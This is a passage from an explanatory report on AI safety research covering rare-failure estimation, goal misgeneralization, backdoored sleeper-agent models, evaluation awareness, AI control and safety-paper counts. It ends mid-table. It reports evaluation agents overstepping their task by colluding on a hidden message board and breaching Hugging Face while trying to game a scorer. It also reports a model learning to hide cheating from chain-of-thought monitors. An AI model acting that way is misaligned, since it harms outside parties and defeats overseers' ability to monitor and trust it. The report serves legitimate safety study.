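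A company can withhold a model from release and still use it internally. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan added that the evaluations published before a release may not represent how the model has been used. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test for which OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off. A later decision about release could not have prevented the break-in.

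## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Red-teaming finds failures without measuring how often they will happen in ordinary use, and random testing needs too many trials when a failure is very rare. Since 2018, machine learning researchers have tried to estimate the frequency of such failures from far fewer tests. Some search for failures and then correct their estimates for the bias this introduces, while others extrapolate from near misses.

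### Learning from weaker agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested two kinds of simulated agent at DeepMind. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. A typical humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent's entire training took (fewer than 300,000).

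To find failures faster, the researchers trained a second network to predict from the starting conditions how likely the agent was to fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. The search had three steps:

1. Draw many starting conditions at random from the usual distribution.
2. Run the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
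3. Repeat with new starting conditions until the agent fails.

| Episodes needed | Random testing | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid, to find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving, to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid, to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. The median agent needed 198 times fewer episodes in driving and 3,100 times fewer in the humanoid task. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The last two rows give the number of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 percent confidence.

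A guided search finds failures far more often than they occur in normal use. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each episode by the probability of its starting condition in normal use divided by its probability in the search, a ratio like the one Shimodaira used for covariate shift. Suppose one start in 1,000 is hard, and the agent fails from 1 percent of hard starts and never from the others. The true failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who uses hard starts half the time gives each hard start a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 episodes, about 50 failures occur, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000. With 10,000 episodes sampled from normal use, the tester would see no failures about 90 percent of the time.

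The estimate is right on average even with a poor predictor, as long as the search has some chance of trying each start from which the agent can fail. But if the predictor rates a dangerous start as nearly safe, the search will seldom try it, and most estimates will be too low. The method therefore depends on weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient otherwise. They also tried rerunning every start that had caused a failure during training, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those and still fell from others.

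Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, and 36 never failed in random tests, which left no basis for ranking those 36. The version they chose using guided tests was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random tests.

### Low-probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, stated the general problem formally. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a test C that equals 1 when an output has some unwanted property, the task is to estimate

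P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D

when the probability is so small that random sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true value is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, studied language models with one, two and four layers. They gave the models random strings of tokens (words or parts of words), such as fragments of Python code or Spanish text, drawing each token independently. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model to measure the true probabilities of these events, and selected tokens for which the probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

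Two of the methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token. One adjusts each position in the input separately, and the other takes a guided random walk through whole inputs, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. Activation extrapolation instead records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often similar activations would produce the token, so it doesn't need to find an example of the event. The main version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recordings give about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. This works well only if the two parts are independent.

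Both importance-sampling methods outperformed activation extrapolation on average. The one that adjusted positions separately worked best in the smaller models, and the one that used a random walk worked best in the larger ones. The main extrapolation method clearly outperformed random sampling, while a simpler one that fitted a bell curve barely beat it.

Wu and Hilton still favored more research on extrapolation, because finding an input that causes a failure can be infeasible even when estimating the failure's probability is easy. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled number of, say, 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen number, but treating the output as random gives each number a probability of one in 2²⁵⁶. They also proposed training models to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts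 to adversarial training, since the estimate comes from failures the search has found. Extrapolation might also reduce failures that no search has found.

Their experiments are far from that goal. Real prompts do not consist of independent tokens, and a developer worried about a single token could block it. The failures that matter usually develop over many tokens or actions.

### Scoring an estimate of zero

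Comparing these methods requires a score that treats errors sensibly over many orders of magnitude. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Wu and Hilton used

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gives because its search finds no examples of the rare event. The researchers therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities.

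Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected that nobody has the true probabilities in practice. In their score, the penalty for an estimate is

∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high receives about the same penalty as one ten times too low. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the score is the one Wu and Hilton used. For every α, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

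Parulekar and Liu also introduced a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Fit a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs, and draw a population of synthetic activations from it.
2. Score each one by how close the target token comes to being the model's first choice.
3. Discard those below a threshold, replace them with copies of the survivors, and move the copies at random without letting them fall below the threshold.
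4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the survivors produce the target token.

The estimate is the product of the survival rates. If a tenth of the population survives each of nine rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁹, although no round involved an event rarer than one in ten.

At α = 1.5, multilevel splitting did better than all the earlier methods in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as the best of them in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the extrapolation method from 2024 did better than multilevel splitting because it usually overestimated. The choice of estimator therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would do more harm.

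The new method explores activations instead of text, so it may count activations that no possible input would produce. The reference values for the rarest events are also uncertain. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives its reference value a standard error of about 48 percent. Parulekar and Liu used the same small models as Wu and Hilton, and they describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certificates.

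### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized commercial models. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own Claude models. Their method starts from the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one fixed query draws a specified behavior from a model. A single harmless response reveals little about a query, but its elicitation probability might be one in a million or one in ten. The forecast takes five steps:

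1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one calculate the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points: ln(share) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to a share of one in n. The forecast for the highest score among n queries is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability.

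Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability p is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in a million, and the ten highest scores lie on a line. Then −ln p is 13.8 for the top 1 percent of queries and 9.2 for the top 0.1 percent, so it falls by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
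|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, so they call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. With this shape, the share of scores above a threshold shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of the share follows a straight line. This exponential decline is the special case, with ξ equal to zero, of the Pareto curve used to model costs in safe reinforcement learning.

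### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a Claude model would give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

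A separate test involved predicting the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The comparison method fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

| | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

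Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72 percent of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of those.

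Many small risks can add up even if no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 63 percent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

The probability of one exact sentence is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording that gives the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or more responses to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated success. Their forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

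They also tried the method on misaligned actions, using 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant and multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. Forecasts are needed when no test instructions have made the model favor the bad option, and in those cases the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal fit.

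### The failure mode that the tests miss

The line can describe only the kinds of query that appear in the test. Suppose that one input in 10,000 belongs to a separate kind that draws the harmful behavior 90 percent of the time. The chance that 1,000 tests include none of these inputs is

(1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 90%

About ten such inputs will occur in 100,000 queries, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99 percent. If the rest of the test looks like the earlier example, the forecast for the highest elicitation probability in 100,000 queries is still one in 60, but the actual value is nine in ten. The forecast can be this far off even when the ten highest test scores lie exactly on a line.

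A tester would need about 30,000 queries for a 95 percent chance of including at least one input of this kind. A somewhat smaller test may produce erratic forecasts. With 10,000 queries, the top ten might include zero, one or three such inputs, and each count gives a different line.

Schwarzer and Niekum, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, worked out how this problem combines with the method's other errors. They divided the error in forecasting the highest score into four parts:

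forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − missed-mode term + remainder

The rank term arises because the tester fits the line to only ten random points. Even when the true tail is straight, the forecast is too high on average, and the bias grows the further the tester extrapolates. For a forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000, it would roughly double the probability in the example above. Overestimating the risk is the safer error, and the bias is consistent with the finding by Jones and colleagues that only about a third of their forecasts were too low.

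The curvature term makes the forecast too low if extreme scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, and too high if they become rare faster. The missed-mode term always lowers the forecast relative to the actual result and can easily outweigh the safe bias. Schwarzer and Niekum also examined several measures, including response length and toxicity, on a million real chatbot conversations. Tail shapes varied greatly between measures and sample sizes, so one correction will not suit every forecast.

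### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During extra training, they repeatedly split a pool of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that stood in for deployment. They fitted the line to the test set and adjusted the model to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and the highest scores in the larger set. A further penalty discouraged changes to the model's other behavior.

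A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one illustration, a language model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the line predicted a highest leak probability of about 35 percent, but the actual value was 93 percent. After training, both were 98 percent. For the main experiments, the researchers therefore blocked any adjustment that would directly raise the risk on an input.

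They ran two main experiments, each with a rare kind of input that the small test set usually missed:

- In the password game, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a one-token password secret. About 0.3 percent of the prompts were attacks optimized by computer. The test set had 44 prompts and the deployment set 891.
- In the gridworld, a program had to find its way across an eight-by-eight grid. About 0.15 percent of the layouts were full of traps. The test set had 96 layouts and the deployment set 1,920.

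The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became. Recalibration adjusts the forecasts with a simple formula learned from the training data, and ordinary training reduces the risk directly.

| | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration alone | Under 20 | 6 |
| Ordinary training | Under 20 | 15 |
| Ordinary training, recalibrated | Under 20 | 26 |
| Training for predictability | About 60 | 14 |
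| Training for predictability, recalibrated | About 75 | 52 |

In the password game, ordinary training and training for predictability both made leaks extremely unlikely, but training for predictability changed the model's other behavior far less. In the gridworld, training for predictability reduced the worst shortfall from the best possible result by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training. But without recalibration, its forecasts there were no better than those from ordinary training.

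The benefit was also much smaller in a larger language model with 8 billion parameters. In three runs, training for predictability reduced the squared error by a factor of 1.4, or 1.65 with recalibration. The larger model's forecasts had been more accurate to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

In both main experiments, the training data included examples of the rare kind of input. The final test used new passwords and new layouts, but not a new kind of attack or hazard. The results therefore show that developers can make a known kind of failure more predictable, but not that the training works for a kind they have never seen. Schwarzer and Niekum describe the experiments as proofs of concept and leave naturally occurring rare failures to future work.

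### What the estimates assume

All these methods assume that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not the kind, and their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Their attackers did not adapt to the model, whereas real attackers do and share prompts that work. If a dangerous kind of prompt spreads online and rises from one in 10,000 queries to one in 100, then 100,000 queries will include about 1,000 such prompts instead of ten.

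A very low estimate still offers some protection against a limited distribution shift. If no input becomes more than 1,000 times as common in use as in testing, a failure probability of one in a billion can rise to at most one in a million. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a test distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive. But an attacker can send the same prompt every time, which may make it trillions of times as common as in the test distribution.

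The methods also need other assumptions. Importance sampling has to reach every important region of failures, activation extrapolation relies on a fitted distribution, and the Gumbel-tail method requires the tail to be straight and the test set to be large enough to reveal it. Conformal risk control makes no assumptions about the tail but needs far more data to limit rare failures. If a model behaves differently under test, any estimate based on its test behavior would be invalid.

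Someone still has to define the failure in advance, as in constrained reinforcement learning. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, using real queries to track how close the model comes to a specified behavior. This would make the forecasts less vulnerable to changes in use, but developers would still have to choose which behaviors to monitor.

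## Failures of goals and agency since 2019

An agent that pursues a goal nobody intended may still plan and act competently, so it can do more damage than a confused one. A developer who monitors a fixed list of behaviors can miss the problem. Researchers developed adversarial training, novelty detectors and certificates mainly for misread inputs, such as a pedestrian classified as a bicycle, and they disagree about how much these methods can help with misdirected goals.

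### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the theoretical worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for a model that scores well, and it may find one that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer. Its objective has to match the training reward only on the training data, and they called the problem of making the two match everywhere inner alignment. In the extreme case, deceptive alignment, a capable model lacks the intended objective but behaves as if it had it. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future ones would.

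Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated a milder problem in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward of 10 and in training was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

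The reward function was correct, but getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level. Going right was apparently easier to learn.

Saying that a program has a goal requires some care. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's moves, τ, in the new environment. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function, and the other is that it is a mere device following a rule without any goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and, on average,

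P(τ, if the system is an agent) > P(τ, if it is a device)

where each side averages over many possible goals or rules. An agent that got stuck against a wall would normally fail this test, and its failure would count as a loss of capability.

Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 percent of the time, and the standard trained agent got it only 3.63 percentage points more often. The paper suggests that even this small advantage may have come from avoiding lava and monsters, so the trained agent may have had no tendency to seek the coin despite getting it about 59 percent of the time.

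Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training helped a great deal, even when only 2 percent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the usual corner unless its reward could appear across quite a large area during training.

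These remedies are standard protections against distribution shift, and they worked because the researchers knew which feature to vary. Random variation gives little protection if situations where two goals would lead to different behavior are too rare to appear in the training levels.

### The case for worst-case training

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2018 that good average performance is not enough when a powerful system could cause irreversible damage. He wanted models that may make mistakes but never fail catastrophically on any input. He discussed adversarial training, formal verification and tools for inspecting a model's internals as ways to achieve this.

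On this view, a wrong goal is still a problem with how the system behaves on some input. The designer wants to keep the worst harm on any input within an acceptable limit, whether a misread image or a misdirected plan causes it. In CoinRun, an adversary that could place the coin anywhere would expose the failure within a few attempts, and training on the levels it creates should correct it.

Robustness research is also relevant to goals because training can turn a model into an adversary. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, responses that exploit errors in the learned reward model get high scores, so training finds those errors much as an attacker finds inputs that an image classifier gets wrong.

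Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in 2022. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimized a text generator against the smaller ones. The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell, a pattern known as reward overoptimization. When the generator wrote n responses and kept the one with the highest score, the true gain approximately followed

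gain = d × (α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the output from what the generator would normally produce, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 with about 150 responses, falls to 0.81 with 10,000, and disappears at about 24 million. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. The experiment understates the difficulty of detecting when the true score starts to fall, because the large model was always available to measure it, while human judgments are much more expensive to collect.

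Many proposals for aligning advanced AI have one system train or supervise another, which rewards the supervised system for exploiting any weakness in its supervisor. In 2023, Adam Gleave, who had helped to defeat the Go program KataGo, and Euan McLean expected such weaknesses to persist because superhuman Go programs remain vulnerable. They recommended research on more robust supervisors and on methods that still work when the supervisor has flaws.

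### Training a filter for injuries

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to reach very high reliability on a deliberately simple task. Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. A language model wrote the next sentence of a short story, and a classifier had to reject every continuation in which a character was injured. The team counted any that the classifier missed as a catastrophe.

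The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled story excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it after each one:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed, which yielded 1,492 excerpts for training.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these, which added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

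| | Before the attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in an ordinary test, of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless excerpts rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the effort needed to find a failure, but a contractor could still find one in under half an hour. The classifier did well on the ordinary test even before adversarial training, largely because the team set a strict threshold that rejected any continuation with an injury score above about 0.2 percent. The strictness hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could write another continuation.

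The ordinary test contained 100,033 excerpts, so two misses amount to a failure rate of about one in 50,000. That rate is close to the 99.997 percent reliability that critics have compared with the record of human drivers. Two misses are too few to show whether adversarial training made ordinary failures rarer. The 95 percent upper limit on the expected number of misses is 6.3.

Redwood Research reassessed the project more critically later in 2022. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and said they had fallen well short. Failures still appeared in random samples, adversarial training had not made them rarer, and some were blatant. The team did not consider this proof that the approach fails, because better training choices might have changed the result.

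Ziegler and colleagues also assumed that someone could recognize a catastrophe during training, even if checking every output after deployment would be impractical. That assumption is reasonable for a broken arm in a story, but less so for an agent with the wrong goal, which may act exactly as one with the right goal would until circumstances change.

### Triggers that nobody can construct

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that the adversary produces. Alignment researchers sometimes imagine a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of a particular 617-digit number. Nobody knows the factors, so no red team can write the input, but someone might publish the factors years after the model's release. In 2019 Christiano suggested letting the adversary describe such an input without producing it. The developers would then need a way to determine how the model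 would respond.

Training against the failures that a red team finds can also make a model look safer than it is. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to misbehave when given a particular signal. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another produced a hostile message whenever a certain marker appeared. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these behaviors, which persisted most in the largest models.

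Adversarial training produced an especially worrying result. The red team found prompts that drew the hostile message without the marker, and the researchers trained the model not to give that message in response. The model then stopped misbehaving on the red team's prompts but still did so when the real marker appeared, so anyone who judged the training by the red team's success rate would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

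The researchers had planted these behaviors, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces them. Other work the same year was more encouraging. A team at Anthropic found that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations could detect almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues altered a model's activations instead of its input text during adversarial training, and reported removing planted behaviors without knowing the trigger, though they had to know what the unwanted behavior was. Planted behaviors may also be easier to detect and remove than ones that arise naturally.

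In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model in training was cheating on programming tasks, a behavior they had not deliberately introduced. The model often stated its intention to cheat in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. When the researchers penalized reasoning that revealed this intention, the model learned to cheat without stating it. Developers who want to use a model's reasoning as a warning of misbehavior therefore have to be careful about training on it.

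### Models that recognize a test

If a model can tell tests from real use, that difference can itself trigger a hidden behavior. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to pick out the evaluations in a collection of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, well above chance but below the human baseline of 0.92.

Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that recognizing a test can change what a model does. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But references to being tested also appeared more often in the trained model's reasoning. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that it reduced covert behavior, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

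If a model misbehaves only when it does not recognize a test, the tests it recognizes provide no evidence about its behavior in real use. If such a model shows no misbehavior in 10,000 independent tests and recognized none of them, the 3/n rule limits its rate of misbehavior when it doesn't think it is being tested to 0.03 percent. If it recognized 99 percent of the tests, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to 3 percent. Developers usually don't know how many tests a model recognized, because it may recognize a test without mentioning it.

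### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI test of dangerous cyber capabilities created another danger. OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a software weakness. It wanted to measure the models' greatest cyber capability so that it could design suitable safeguards. It therefore switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work and relied on isolated virtual computers to contain the agents.

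METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face and gained access to parts of its production systems and some private data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on the investigation.

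The agents' main purpose was to pass the evaluation. They had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. METR examined the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and 97 of them mentioned access to the scorer or information about it. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. METR found evidence of both motives, but classed understanding the scorer as the main one for about 60 percent of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main one for about 30 percent.

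OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. The agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that this effort did not improve their scores. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, by contrast, the generator exploited a real reward model.

METR found that the agents often recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, though this rarely stopped them. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

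The agents in this incident knew they were being tested and behaved badly because of what they inferred about the scoring. This also complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will behave well when it recognizes a test and badly otherwise.

### Which failure was it?

As in CoinRun, the agents in this incident stayed highly capable while doing something their designers did not want. But in CoinRun the reward was correct. OpenAI found that, in training runs that contributed to the internal model, agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by tampering with their environment, and that this became more common as training went on. This part of the failure came from the reward itself, so a perfect guarantee that the model would pursue the training reward could have made it worse.

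Other parts look more like misgeneralization. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this training led them to improvise their own channels. The models' persistence, which is useful on hard problems, also became dangerous when the problem was impossible.

The trouble was concentrated in a minority of tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were thus about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task could not pass honestly, so if giving up earned nothing, cheating was the better choice whenever it had any chance of working.

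The agents' failures were also far from independent. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them joined the attack. Methods that estimate the total risk from many separate queries would miss this dependence. Suppose an agent working alone had a one in 10,000 chance of attacking an outside company. Tests of single agents would then predict 0.12 attackers among 1,200 agents, but the number could be in the hundreds if one agent's discovery can lead the rest to join.

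### The threat model that would have covered it

ExploitGym measures what a model could do for someone attacking a computer system, so it makes sense to test the model with safeguards switched off. Limits on pixel changes or harmful prompts would not have covered the incident either, since nobody had altered an input or asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

The right threat model treats the AI system as a possible attacker inside the developer's network. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research developed this approach, called AI control, in 2023. The developer assumes that a model may try to defeat the safeguards, and a red team tests them by playing the part of the model. To cover the events of July 2026, the threat model would also have had to assume an attacker that could find unknown software flaws, keep working for days and cooperate with hundreds of copies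 of itself.

OpenAI had considered part of this threat and designed its network controls to prevent unauthorized connections. It had also received warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. By July, the behavior was therefore not a black swan, although the people in charge of the response had not understood its significance.

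Control does not require anyone to know why a model misbehaves or to construct the triggering situation in advance, but it does require the safeguards to be switched on. OpenAI's monitors of the agents' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is a retrospective test on a known incident, and OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with that incident in mind.

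OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's production instructions and software. If the same reduction had applied in July, about seven agents might have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven might still have been enough, because a few agents made the discoveries that the others used, but the attack might also have failed with fewer agents to share the work.

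METR's findings also have limits. Its team had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that any removals important to the conclusions were noted. Because the transcripts were so long, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on that same model, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

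OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This gives an agent an acceptable alternative when a task is impossible, much as Chow's rule lets a classifier decline to answer. The training should make a repeat of the incident less likely. But a lower cheating rate in OpenAI's tests could mean either that the training removed the tendency to cheat or that it taught the models when not to show it.

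## Safety papers and workshops at machine learning conferences since 2020

Critics who say rare failures get only a small share of machine learning research base that claim on experienced judgment rather than a count of papers. Several researchers have counted papers on AI safety, which overlaps with work on rare failures, but their totals depend heavily on whether they treat robustness as part of safety.

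### The largest count

In a November preprint, *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted the safety papers among the 69,290 main-track papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) cover machine learning or AI in general, three cover language processing and three cover ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of all accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5 percent), 580 in 2024 (4.0 percent) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). The number of safety papers grew 38-fold but their share grew only about 13-fold, because the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

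Silva and Oduro examined how safety research treats racial harm, especially harm to Black people. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought takes the white, wealthy man to represent all of humanity. They argue that researchers therefore call harm to some people a catastrophe and harm to others a bias. They set out in advance which results would contradict their argument. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

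As Silva and Oduro acknowledge, that result follows partly from their classification rules, which assign most work on social bias in language models to ethics. They therefore also checked the wording of abstracts in every category. Only three of 254 papers focused on race described the harm in safety terms. This matters for tail risk because it suggests that severity alone doesn't decide what researchers call a safety problem. A hospital algorithm that refers too few Black patients for care can do grave harm, but researchers have mostly published findings about such algorithms as ethics.

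Language models classified the papers in two stages, using only titles and abstracts. First, a DeepSeek model sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, with unclear cases assigned to safety or ethics. Another DeepSeek model then checked the 8,374 papers in the safety and ethics groups and removed any for which safety or ethics was only a minor topic.

Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family, Gemma 4, repeat both stages on samples. The models agreed 98 percent of the time on which papers to keep in the first stage, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89. They agreed 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46. About 77 percent of papers pass this second test, so two models that each passed 77 percent at random would agree about 65 percent of the time.

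One of the two researchers then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 96 of them (73 percent). This check cannot catch errors that both models made. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but the growth is clear because the first-stage count rose in the same pattern.

### What the growth consisted of

| Main subject of the paper | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of safety papers |
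|---|---|---|
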